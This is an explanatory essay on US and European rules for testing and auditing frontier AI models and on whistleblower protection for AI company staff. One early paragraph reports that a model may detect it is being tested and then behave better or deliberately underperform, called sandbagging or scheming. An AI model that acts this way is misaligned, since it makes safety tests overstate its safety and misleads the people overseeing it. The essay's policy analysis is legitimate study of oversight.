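How testers count attempts can also decide the result. *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the risks of AI, compares eight companies' reported testing with the European code. It lists flexible limits on the amount of text in cyber tests and "pass@5" scores in tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Under pass@5, a model passes a task if any of five attempts succeeds. A model with a 20% chance of success on each independent attempt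 scores 20% on a single try but 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%, on pass@5. If the danger threshold is 50%, the company could report the model as either below it or well above it. Pass@5 is the better measure when an attacker can check which answer works, as with a computer exploit, but it is less suitable when each failed attempt takes months in a laboratory.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Artificial scenarios often contain clues, such as an implausibly convenient password or a company with no history. If a model behaves better when it detects them, the test overstates its safety. It may also perform worse than it can, which researchers call sandbagging. The European code requires testers to minimise this risk, and the Senate bill counts a system that hides its true capabilities as "scheming". Testers can make scenarios more realistic, read the model's reasoning or train it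 to try harder, but none of these methods guarantees that they will see its normal behaviour.

A clean result can still be useful evidence. If skilled virologists spend a month with a version of the model that has no safeguards and can't get it through the first three of 20 steps, the model is probably far from being able to complete the task. The evidence is much weaker if the model completes 11 steps and the threshold is 12, or if the testers saw only the public version and it refused to answer. Readers can't tell these cases apart if a company reports only "no unacceptable risk found".

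### What a statute can require

Legislators can't make a test conclusive, but they can require a developer to publish enough for others to judge how strong it was. Compare two statements that Larkspur might put in a transparency report:

> We red-teamed the model for biological risk and found that its safeguards were effective.

> Eight virologists and four engineers spent 1,920 hours testing the model, with and without safeguards. They attempted each of 20 tasks up to five times. We set the threshold before they started. They did not test the image features we added in August.

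The first would probably satisfy the state laws' requirement for a summary, if it was accurate. The second gives the method, effort and limits, and would not help an attacker. Larkspur could keep the questions and successful jailbreaks out of the public version and send them to a government agency in confidence.

A duty to publish these facts would be easy to enforce, like a specific promise in a framework, whereas a dispute about whether testing was "adequate" would need experts on both sides. The FRONTIER Act already has a similar rule, but it covers only the outside organisations that would assess the largest developers, which would have to report their methods, the materials they reviewed and any limits on their work. The developer's own transparency report would have to cover its assessments and results, but the bill does not expressly require it to explain the method. Congress could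 add that to the list of what the report must contain.

The European code also requires a company to tell the regulator under what foreseeable conditions its justification for release would no longer hold. Larkspur might write that its conclusion depends on the weights staying secret, or on no one connecting the model to automated laboratory equipment. Officials would then know which later events should prompt a new test.

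A minimum level of effort is harder to legislate. A rule requiring 20 business days of testing prevents a developer from finishing in a weekend, but the developer could still assign inexperienced staff, and a minor update may not need four weeks. An agency could set minimums by type of risk, exempt models that are no more capable than an earlier one, and revise the minimums as testing methods improve.

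A statute should not make a release depend on a red team finding nothing. A developer could meet that condition most easily by hiring a weak team, giving it little access and ending the test early.

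## Who checks the developer's work from outside?

The state laws require large developers to describe their own testing. An outside reviewer can check whether a developer followed its framework (a compliance audit) or whether the framework and safeguards are good enough (an adequacy assessment).

Suppose a developer called Tamarack promises in its framework on biological weapons to test every new model with 50 multiple-choice questions on virology and to have a vice-president read the score before release. Tamarack keeps both promises and files the records. A compliance auditor compares the records with the promises and reports that Tamarack complied. An adequacy assessor reads the same records and fails Tamarack, because a quiz can't show how far a novice could get in the laboratory with the model's help, and because the framework doesn't require Tamarack to hold the model back, whatever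 the score.

A more careful developer can test enough and still fail a compliance audit. If it promises four weeks of expert red-teaming and the team stops after three, an adequacy assessor may find that three weeks were enough, but a compliance auditor still has to decide whether the missing week is a material deviation.

Only Illinois has enacted a duty to hire an outside checker, and it chose the compliance audit.

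| Law or bill | Who must hire an outsider | What the outsider judges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Developers of covered models, every year from 2026 | Compliance with the bill's safety duties |
| SB 53 (California) | Nobody | |
| Amended RAISE Act (New York) | Nobody | |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Large frontier developers, every year from 2028 | Compliance with the act's section on frameworks and reports |
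| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 text) | Large frontier developers, every year | Compliance with the framework |
| FRONTIER Act, highest tier | Very large frontier developers, with a report at least every six months | Adequacy of the framework and safeguards |

### Audit clauses that legislators dropped

California's SB 1047 would have required a yearly compliance audit starting on 1 January 2026. The audit would have covered, among other duties, the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. An auditor could hardly have checked compliance with that ban without judging the risk, so the audit would have come close to an adequacy assessment.

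An amended version of SB 53 would also have required large developers to hire an auditor every year to assess whether they complied with their own safety protocols, with the results going to the attorney general, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). This requirement was removed before the bill passed. The committee lists similar deletions from bills on health-care AI and companion chatbots.

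Early drafts of New York's RAISE Act also required an annual audit, and some descriptions of the law still include one, but New York's current law does not. The March 2026 amendment replaced the original act with a text modelled on California's. New York requires only that large developers disclose how they use outside evaluators. Morrison Foerster contrasts the Illinois audit with both states' laws, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls the audit a significant step beyond them.

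### The Illinois audit

The annual audit that the Illinois General Assembly requires from 2028 covers all of section 10, which includes the framework, the transparency reports, the summaries of internal risk, the ban on misleading statements and the rules on redaction. The auditor sees the unredacted documents, and may be the first outsider able to judge whether the developer needed to black out a passage. The duty to report critical safety incidents is in another section, so an auditor would check whether the developer follows the incident procedures in its framework, but not necessarily whether it reported every incident to the state on time.

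The auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm that has hired such specialists before could qualify. Read literally, the clause does not require the firm to assign any of them to the audit, though the report must list who worked on the audit.

Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment cannot depend on the result. The act does not define "financial interest". Owning shares in the developer clearly counts, but it is less clear whether a $20 million consulting contract does. The act also does not limit how many years a developer can use the same audit firm, or require a waiting period before an auditor takes a job with the developer.

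The auditor's report must contain:

- a description of whether the developer "has substantially complied" with the section;
- any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommendations for improvement;
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the developer has given senior staff the power to carry them out;
- the names of the people involved and any conflicts of interest;
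- the methods of the audit and the kind of information the auditor reviewed;
- the lead auditor's signature.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. These officials can ask for access to the report, but the act gives them only the redacted version. Another clause exempts any unredacted audit reports they hold from public records requests, so the drafters evidently expected officials to obtain some, perhaps during an investigation. The act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so a developer that hires its first auditor in December 2028 may publish nothing until well into 2029.

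The penalty clause covers a developer that fails to have an audit performed. A critical audit report is not in itself a violation, but the attorney general can seek a penalty for any broken promise it describes.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit as part of a broader regulatory shift from documents written by developers to independent verification. That description is accurate but incomplete, because the auditor mostly checks the developer's conduct against promises the developer wrote. Tamarack would probably get a clean report. Its most likely problem is the ban on misleading statements. If Tamarack told the public that its quiz proved its models safe, the auditor would have to consider whether that claim was materially misleading.

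### Two layers in the FRONTIER Act

The compliance audit in the U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act repeats much of the Illinois clause word for word, with two important differences. The federal auditor could demand access to personnel and systems, while the Illinois clause mentions only "materials", which may not include interviews with engineers. But the federal audit would cover only whether the developer follows its framework. The under secretary would check whether the framework itself meets the federal minimum rules.

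Very large developers would also need an adequacy assessment from an independent verification organisation (IVO), which the under secretary licenses for this work. The Great American AI Act, the June 2026 discussion draft, would have required a licensed organisation to assess every large frontier developer for both compliance and adequacy. The July text reserves the adequacy assessment for very large developers.

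To get a licence, an applicant must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan with its benchmarks, methods and staff qualifications. Once hired, it decides how often to report, but at least every six months. It examines the developer's internal use of its models as well as its releases. Each report would start a fixed sequence:

1. The IVO sends the report to the under secretary and the developer at the same time, which makes it harder for the developer to bargain over the wording before officials read it.
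2. Within 14 days, the developer describes the corrections it has made or intends to make.
3. Within seven more days, the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether those corrections are adequate.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the under secretary the main findings and the IVO's opinion, and publishes a redacted copy of the report.

If new information overturns an earlier finding, the IVO must file a supplemental report within seven days. The under secretary can order an extra assessment at any time, for example after a critical safety incident. An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can then consider an emergency order.

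Otherwise, the consequences of a bad assessment are uncertain. The bill itself requires the developer to answer the recommendations but not to carry them out. The under secretary would have to specify in rules when corrective action is mandatory.

The IVO judges whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model brings its users $20 billion in benefits a year and has a 1% yearly chance of contributing to a $500 billion disaster. The expected loss is $5 billion a year, so the model passes. But if a rival's model without the same danger would give those users $18 billion of the same benefits, the riskier model adds only $2 billion, and on that comparison it fails. The bill does not specify which comparison to make. Experts in virology or computer security also may not be good at estimating economic benefits, and nobody can measure a 1% chance of disaster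 with confidence. The under secretary's minimum requirements for assessments could settle the method. Without them, two careful IVOs might reach opposite verdicts on the same evidence.

The bill would also protect IVOs from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed. The exception is death or serious injury from wilful misconduct, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. One disaster could cost far more than any auditing firm is worth, so few would take the work without protection. But this leaves the threat of losing their licence as the main incentive for IVOs to do the work properly. The under secretary must revoke the licence if models that the IVO verified fail to meet the standard, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make.

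### California licenses no one and registers everyone

Governor Newsom signed two bills on AI auditors on 9 September 2026, and neither requires a developer to hire one.

SB 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating auditors as independent verification organisations. The FRONTIER Act uses the same name, but California's designation is weaker. It is a mark of expertise in assessing AI risks, and under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to engage such an organisation to operate in the state. A developer might still want to, because if someone sues it over harm from its AI system, an audit that followed the recognised standards is relevant, though not conclusive, evidence.

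AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. SB 813 defines the term as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. The public can report misconduct by a registered auditor, and the agency can remove an offender from the register and refer the case to the attorney general.

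The legislature softened one of the auditor independence rules before enactment. Earlier drafts would have barred an auditor from taking a job with a client within 12 months of the audit. The enacted version, according to the legislative digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), bars auditors from seeking or accepting such a job while taking part in the audit. This does little to stop an auditor from being lenient in the hope of being hired later.

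Illinois will require developers to hire auditors but will have no register of auditors for them to choose from, while California will have a register that no frontier developer has to use. California's register may not be ready in time for the first Illinois audits, which are due a year before it has to open.

### What developers have offered voluntarily

The companies' September 2026 accord with the president includes outside safety audits, but it is not legally enforceable. In the same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to embedded evaluators, who are outside specialists working within the company. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators might notice in March that a team has quietly dropped a test, whereas an annual auditor might find the gap in the files the following January. The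 drawback is that embedded evaluators have daily contact with the people they are supposed to judge.

A company can withdraw a voluntary pledge, but it can also make the pledge binding by writing it into its frontier AI framework. If Anthropic's framework said that embedded evaluators would review every release, the state laws would require the company to comply for as long as the promise stayed there. Readers could start to judge how serious the pledges are by checking whether they appear in the frameworks.

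Some developers have asked for compulsory checks. Anthropic and OpenAI supported Illinois's SB 315. In 2024, Anthropic had argued that third-party testing would eventually become a legal requirement but that nobody yet knew the right standards. By June 2026, its CEO, Dario Amodei, wanted qualified outsiders to test every model above a computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. He compared this to aircraft certification and wanted the government to be able to block or reverse a release. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes his essay alongside an Anthropic proposal under which the evaluator would publish a review of the developer's risk report, including whether the redactions were appropriate and where the evaluator disagreed. This adequacy assessment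 would go well beyond what Illinois enacted.

### Is there anyone to do the audits?

Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Such standards exist for company accounts but not for frontier AI frameworks. TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and two other trade associations made this argument against an earlier version of AB 1405, calling the present system of AI auditing "virtually non-existent". They wanted auditors to have professional credentials, owe a duty of confidentiality and face legal consequences for misconduct. These requests are reasonable, and AB 1405 as enacted meets some of them.

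The lack of standards is a much bigger problem for adequacy assessments than for compliance audits. An auditor doesn't need a new theory of AI safety to check whether Tamarack asked its 50 questions. The trade associations' objection is more reasonable when an assessor has to decide how many questions would be enough. Supporters answer that standards will not appear until somebody has to use them.

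The dispute over SB 813 was about who should write the standards. Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, sponsored the bill. In the June 2026 draft, a seven-member state commission would have published both minimum standards and an advanced tier for systems that went substantially further. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, liked this because experts could update the standards without new legislation and a careful developer could prove that it exceeded the minimum. The Chamber of Commerce replied that no seven people could understand AI in medicine, finance, transport and every other field, and that established standards bodies use thousands of experts. TechNet feared that California would add to a patchwork of state schemes, since Ohio and Connecticut were working on their own, and that developers would face technically incompatible "best practices".

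The critics won much of this argument. The enacted law has no commission and no tiers, and it directs the agency to draw on existing standards and convene working groups that include engineers from competing companies. Fathom kept the idea of state-designated verifiers but lost the state body that would have defined good safety practice. An adequacy assessor would have found that body useful.

TechNet's concern about a patchwork of state rules applies more to California's general scheme, which covers all AI systems, than to frontier models. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and one well-designed audit could serve several states if those states agreed to accept it.

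Because there are few developers, the audits would also require few auditors. Suppose ten companies need a yearly compliance audit and four of them also need two adequacy assessments a year. That makes 18 engagements a year. If each takes eight specialists six weeks, the work adds up to 864 specialist-weeks, or about 18 people working full time. Even if the true figure is five times higher, it is 90 people. But AI companies want to hire the same specialists and can pay them more.

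The federal and Illinois texts treat a shortage of auditors differently. Under the FRONTIER Act, the adequacy duty would begin only a year after the under secretary first licenses an IVO with room for a client, so if nobody qualified, the duty would never start. The Government Accountability Office would report to Congress every year on the number of IVOs, their capacity and their independence. Illinois makes no allowance for a shortage, so a developer that could not find a qualified auditor in 2028 would still be breaking the law. That at least gives developers a reason to help an auditing profession develop, whereas they might be content to wait under the federal bill.

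Developers also worry about secrets. An auditor may see unpublished safeguards, results on biological weapons and details of how a company protects its weights, and each additional person who knows these things is another target for spies. Illinois lets the developer require that reviews take place on its premises and forbid copying or even note-taking. The FRONTIER Act allows the same for compliance audits. These measures address most of the concern, but a developer could also use them to obstruct an auditor, who would struggle to document 300 test results without notes. The federal bill is more careful about adequacy assessments, requiring security rules to be "narrowly tailored" and the IVO's report to describe any material limit on its access. Illinois would benefit from adopting both requirements.

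The existing texts deal least well with the objection that the developer chooses and pays its own auditor. A ban on payment by results stops the crudest abuse, but a developer can still hire someone friendlier next year. That threat is serious in a market this small, because an auditor with four clients of equal size loses a quarter of its income when one leaves.

Anthropic suggests using government money or pooled funding so that evaluators do not depend on any one company. Illinois already has most of what it would need to do this, because its act requires each large developer to pay a share of the state's costs of administering the law. The legislature could collect audit fees in the same way and let the emergency management agency assign the auditors. Developers would still pay for the work, but auditors would no longer have to fear losing a client over a harsh report.

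## Why did existing law leave employees of AI companies exposed?

Because a developer's staff are there every day, while an auditor may visit only once a year, they may be the only people who know that a test went badly or never took place. American law already gave them some protection if they reported what they knew, but most of it depended on the employer having broken a law, and a company that released a dangerous model often hadn't broken any.

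American employers can generally dismiss staff for any reason or none. A whistleblower statute makes an exception by prohibiting retaliation for certain reports. To use it, an employee normally has to show that she reported something the statute covers to someone it names, and that her employer punished her for doing so.

Suppose that in early 2024, when no state had a frontier AI law, Larkspur discovers that its model could help novices grow a dangerous virus. A researcher tells her manager that the safeguards are too weak, but Larkspur releases the model anyway. She then writes to the state attorney general, and Larkspur fires her. Whether she has a legal case depends mainly on which state she works in.

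| Law | Whom it protects | What they may report | Main gap for a safety researcher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Employees | Suspected violations of a law or rule | Dangers that break no law |
| New York Labor Law, section 740 | Employees, former employees and individual contractors | Suspected violations, or a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety | Warnings to the press or the public |
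| Dodd-Frank Act (federal) | People who have reported to the SEC in writing | Possible securities violations | Dangers unconnected to investors |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act (federal) | Employees of companies with publicly registered securities | Fraud and breaches of SEC rules | The same, and most staff of private companies |

### California and New York

OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, so California's law matters most. Section 1102.5, reproduced on FindLaw, forbids retaliation against an employee who has "reasonable cause to believe" that her information discloses a violation of a statute, rule or regulation. She can report it to a government agency, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate, and she can refuse to take part in an illegal activity. An employer that retaliates owes her a civil penalty of up to $10,000 on top of other remedies.

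The researcher's belief can be mistaken if it is reasonable, but it must be about lawbreaking. In early 2024 no statute required Larkspur to test its model for biological risk or to hold it back if it failed. If Larkspur had advertised the model as unable to help with weapons, she might have argued that the company broke consumer protection law. Her protection would then depend on the advertisement and have little to do with the virus. She would also have to find the right statute before speaking, which is a lot to expect of a virologist.

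Section 1102.5 also leaves out contractors. The Institute for Law & AI considers this a serious gap because AI companies often use contractors for red-teaming and safety evaluations. A contractor who works full time for one company might persuade a court that she is an employee, but she would have to report her concerns before knowing whether the law protected her.

California employees may also have a claim outside the statute. Luskin (2025) points out in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that the state's courts let people sue over a firing that violates public policy, and she believes this gives AI employees significant rights. It may help less with new dangers than she suggests. California courts require the policy to come from a constitution, statute or regulation, so the researcher would again need to cite a law, though perhaps one less closely connected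 to what Larkspur did. The claim also concerns dismissal, and a company can punish someone in other ways, such as moving her off the project.

New York used to be stricter with whistleblowers than California. In *Quirk v Emergency Housing Group* (2003), the state's Appellate Division held that an employee had to prove an actual violation of law that also endangered public health or safety. An employee who was honestly mistaken about the law would therefore lose, as would one who reported a real danger that no law prohibited. The legislature later broadened section 740, with effect from 26 January 2022, according to the New York State Department of Labor's *Notice of Employee Rights, Protections, and Obligations Under Labor Law Section 740*.

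The current text, the New York State Senate's *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*, protects reports of either a suspected violation or a substantial and specific danger. If Larkspur's researcher had worked in New York, she would have had a reasonable case, because she could describe a particular model, the steps it helped with and the rate at which its safeguards failed. A colleague who feared that AI in general might one day escape human control would have more trouble showing a specific danger.

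Before going to a public body, the New York employee must make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and give the employer a reasonable chance to fix the problem. She can skip this if the danger is imminent and serious, if she reasonably expects the company to destroy evidence, or if she reasonably believes the supervisor already knows and will not act. Larkspur's researcher had told her manager, so she would meet this requirement. She has two years to sue and can ask for her job back, lost pay and, if the retaliation was wilful, punitive damages.

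### Federal securities law

Congress has protected people who report financial wrongdoing much more fully than people who report dangerous technology. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment markets, enforces the whistleblower provisions of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The SEC's *Whistleblower Protections* (2024) says that an employee who suffers retaliation can sue for reinstatement and double back pay, but only if she had already reported a possible securities violation to the agency in writing. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that reporting only to the company does not count.

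The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees who report internally, to federal agencies or to members of Congress. It covers companies with registered securities and the subsidiaries in their consolidated accounts, according to the text in the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's *Sarbanes Oxley Act (SOX)*. A researcher at Google DeepMind therefore had this protection through its parent, Alphabet, while one at OpenAI or Anthropic generally did not. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public in September 2026, which would bring their staff under the act.

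Even then, the report has to concern fraud or SEC rules. An employee may have protection if she reports that Larkspur falsely told investors it had tested a model for biological risk. But if Larkspur tests the model, finds the danger, discloses it to investors and releases the model anyway, she has nothing to report under either act.

One SEC rule is broader because it applies to private companies and to people who are not employees. Rule 21F-17 prohibits impeding anyone from contacting the agency about a possible securities violation, for instance by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. In 2023 the SEC brought a case over separation agreements at Monolith Resources, a privately held company. It also charged the games company Activision Blizzard, whose agreements let former staff talk to regulators but required them to notify the company if an agency asked for information.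 Only the SEC can enforce the rule, so an employee who has signed such an agreement can't sue under it.

### The exit agreements and the right to warn

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI's exit agreement banned departing staff from criticising the company for life and forbade them even to acknowledge that the agreement existed (quoted in Willison, 2024). Anyone who refused to sign, or signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned by working there. At OpenAI this stake was often worth millions of dollars.

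OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes him as saying that he had not known about the clause and that it should never have been in any document. Windows Central describes a leaked memo in which the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that his team had noticed the problem about a month earlier. OpenAI then removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard paperwork and released former employees from it, except where the promise was mutual.

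OpenAI never used the clause, but the threat of it could still have kept former employees quiet. If everyone who signed complied, OpenAI had no reason to use it. People who had signed also could not say publicly why they were silent. Suppose a former researcher had $3 million in vested equity and a concern she was 70% sure about. To warn the public, she would have had to risk that equity knowing she might be wrong.

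Existing law did little about this. Section 1102.5 forbids company rules that stop employees from reporting illegality to the government, but it does not ban agreements not to criticise an employer in public. In July 2024 whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate whether OpenAI's agreements had broken Rule 21F-17. They alleged that the agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities and to give up any whistleblower award. OpenAI replied that its policies protected the right to make such disclosures. If the allegation was accurate, the consent clause was more restrictive than Activision's notice clause. The SEC's list of enforcement actions, last updated in April 2025, includes no case against OpenAI, though that does not show that the agreements were lawful.

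Thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter on 4 June 2024, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, according to Whistleblower Network News, and six of the thirteen signed anonymously, according to The Hill. The Right to Warn letter described the legal gap directly. Ordinary protections "focus on illegal activity", the signatories wrote, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked the companies for four commitments:

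1. not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or retaliate by interfering with vested benefits;
2. to set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation;
3. to support a culture of open criticism, with allowances for trade secrets;
4. not to retaliate against staff who make risk-related confidential information public after other channels have failed.

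The fourth request went furthest beyond existing law. New York's section 740, the more protective of the two state laws, does not protect an employee's disclosure to the press, no matter how many managers have ignored her.

OpenAI pointed to an anonymous integrity hotline and a new Safety and Security Committee. The Decoder noted that Altman, the chief executive, sat on the committee. An employee with a complaint about one of his decisions might well have wanted to take it elsewhere, which the second request was meant to allow.

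### Resignations as warnings

Staff who disagree with a company's approach to safety can also leave and say why. In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI, where they jointly led the team on controlling future superhuman AI. VentureBeat reported that their departures added to concern about OpenAI's safety practices.

The resignation that drew the most attention came on 8 September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Gambling with our lives* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by Fortune. Neither company immediately answered the agency's request for comment. Anthropic had recently said it was acting to put safety before speed when the two conflicted.

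Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems act as intended), did answer. He wrote that Coxon was correct and gave his own estimate of the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade as above 10% (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He believed Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for making superintelligent systems safe.

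Coxon accused his employers of recklessness, but he did not report a specific violation. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up*. He feared that the pressure to race would lead companies to skip steps in the future. Section 1102.5 does not cover such a warning, and it would probably be too general even for New York's law.

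His finances also made it easier to speak. He had been at Anthropic for four months, and employees' stock doesn't start to vest until they have been there for six. A colleague with five years of equity would have had more to lose under an agreement like OpenAI's old one. Hubinger criticised the state of his company's work while employed there, which suggests that Anthropic tolerates a good deal of public dissent. But managers could stop tolerating it, and a less senior employee may not want to take that risk.

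### Do employees use the protection they have?

Employees can't rely on a whistleblowing procedure they have never seen. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* of July 2025 found that OpenAI was the only one of seven AI companies to have published its full whistleblowing policy, and that it had done so only after the reports about its exit agreements. The others may have had good internal policies, but applicants, contractors and former employees could not compare them, and outsiders could not check whether they allowed staff to go to a regulator. Six people signed the 2024 letter anonymously, which is slight evidence that some signatories were still afraid after OpenAI had withdrawn its clause.

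Research on other industries offers more support for rewarding whistleblowers than for only protecting them. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 to find out who had exposed each one. Employees exposed 41% of the cases in health care, compared with 14% in other industries. The economists attributed much of the difference to a federal law that gives people who expose fraud against the government a share of the money it recovers. Such cases are common in health care because the government pays so many of the bills.

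The study compares industries rather than running an experiment, so health care may differ in other ways, and it counts only discovered frauds. It also found that 82% of the named employees in the study said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their duties changed significantly, though employees who did not suffer may have been less likely to be named. Still, an AI researcher who read those figures would want more than a right to sue after retaliation, especially if her equity was worth many times her salary.

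### The employers' case for limits

Employers have good reason to object to an unlimited right to disclose, because an employee who believes a model is dangerous may also hold the information a rival would need to copy it. Section 1102.5 therefore exempts an employer's action against someone who violates the confidentiality of trade secrets. This exemption could remove most of the protection if companies claimed trade secrets as broadly against whistleblowers as they might when redacting their reports.

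William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee who supported the letter, distinguishes trade secrets from other confidential information in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*. He uses "trade secrets" for information that would let another organisation replicate a system and would take away the company's competitive advantage. "Confidential information" is wider and includes internal discussions and safety systems that give no such advantage. By these definitions, Larkspur's training method is a trade secret, but its safeguards' 5% failure rate is only confidential, because knowing it would not help anyone build the model.

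Some confidential information, such as the prompts that got past Larkspur's safeguards, would also help attackers if the researcher published it. That is a strong reason to keep reports to an agency confidential, but only a weak reason to stop researchers from making them.

Mistaken reports are unavoidable when the risks are uncertain. Suppose 20 employees of a large developer report a serious danger each year and only two are right. If each investigation costs $50,000, the company spends $1 million a year to find two real dangers. That is a modest price, equal to 0.2% of the $500 million revenue threshold for large developers under the state laws. A public false alarm could cost far more in lost customers, so employers have a fair reason to want to answer concerns before they become public.

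A few reports will be dishonest. For example, an employee who expects to be fired for poor work might invent a safety concern to make himself harder to dismiss. New York's law lets an employer defend itself by showing that it acted for a reason other than the report, and a court can order an employee who brought a baseless suit to pay the employer's legal fees. The risk of paying those fees may also deter an honest employee with an uncertain case. Requiring employees to tell a supervisor first has a similar trade-off, because the company can correct a misunderstanding but also learns whom to suspect if a regulator later contacts it.

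## What do the new whistleblower provisions protect?

California's SB 53 closed part of that gap in two ways. It imposed safety duties on frontier developers, so any employee in the state can now report a breach of those duties under the older section 1102.5. It also added a chapter to the Labor Code that protects a smaller group, "covered employees", when they report certain dangers, even if the company has broken no law.

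The first change may matter more in practice. According to the Institute for Law & AI, any employee can now report to the authorities a misleading statement about safety, a missing transparency report, an incident the company failed to report, or a failure to keep a commitment in the developer's framework. None of these was clearly illegal before 2026.

### Who is covered in California, and for which reports

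The California Legislature defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A biologist who tests models for weapons knowledge clearly qualifies, but many other jobs are debatable. Under the same chapter of the law, critical safety incidents include a theft of model weights that leads to a loss of property. The Institute points out that a broad reading would therefore cover anyone with some responsibility for information security, which could be a large share of the staff. A court might instead limit the term to the safety team, or to the few members who work on catastrophic risk. An employee has to guess which reading a court would adopt before she reports a danger.

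It is unclear whether the chapter protects people who build the models. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, was a pretraining researcher. Someone who works on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, may notice a dangerous capability before the safety team does, but on the narrow reading the chapter would not protect a researcher who reported it.

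The chapter does not mention contractors or former employees. It applies to every frontier developer regardless of revenue, except for the rules on internal channels, which apply only to large developers.

To be protected, a covered employee must have "reasonable cause to believe" either that the developer has violated SB 53's rules on frameworks, reports and honest statements, or that a catastrophic risk from its work creates a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety. As under section 1102.5, the belief can be wrong as long as it was reasonable.

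The second ground has a high threshold, since a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 victims or over $1 billion in damage. But these figures apply to the size of the possible harm, and the employee does not have to think that harm is likely. If she sees a 5% chance that a flaw will lead to 200 deaths, she can reasonably call this a catastrophic risk, even though the expected number of deaths is only 10. She cannot use the second ground if the worst plausible outcome is 30 deaths, however likely those deaths are.

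The threshold also excludes many security problems. Suppose an engineer finds that a server holding a model's weights still has its factory password. Nobody has stolen anything, so no incident has occurred. To be protected for reporting this, she would have to connect the password to a possible theft, and the theft to an attack with more than 50 victims. She would have a simpler case if the developer's framework promised strong passwords, because the company would then have broken the law.

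The chapter also leaves out many other concerns, as a dispute from January 2026 shows. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and that the dismissal had nothing to do with her concerns. SB 53 was already in force, but its definition of catastrophic risk does not cover harm to children from a chatbot's conversations. To be protected, she would have needed to show that she had reported a violation of some law.

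### Recipients, contracts and notices

A covered employee may report a danger to the California attorney general, to a federal authority, to someone with authority over her, or to another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. She can also call the attorney general's whistleblower hotline. The act does not define "federal authority", and the Institute doubts that it includes members of Congress.

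The list omits California's Office of Emergency Services, although that agency receives developers' own incident reports. An employee can still report a violation of law to the office under section 1102.5, because it is a government agency. To report a danger that breaks no law, she has to go to the attorney general, who may send the report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. The reports are exempt from public records requests, and from 2027 the attorney general must publish an anonymised yearly summary of them.

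Reporting a danger to the attorney general may involve disclosing trade secrets. A 2016 federal law protects people who disclose a secret to an official in confidence, but only if their sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An evaluator who sends the attorney general unpublished details of a dangerous but legal model might therefore face a trade secret suit. She could argue that the suit is itself retaliation, but no court has decided whether it would be under SB 53.

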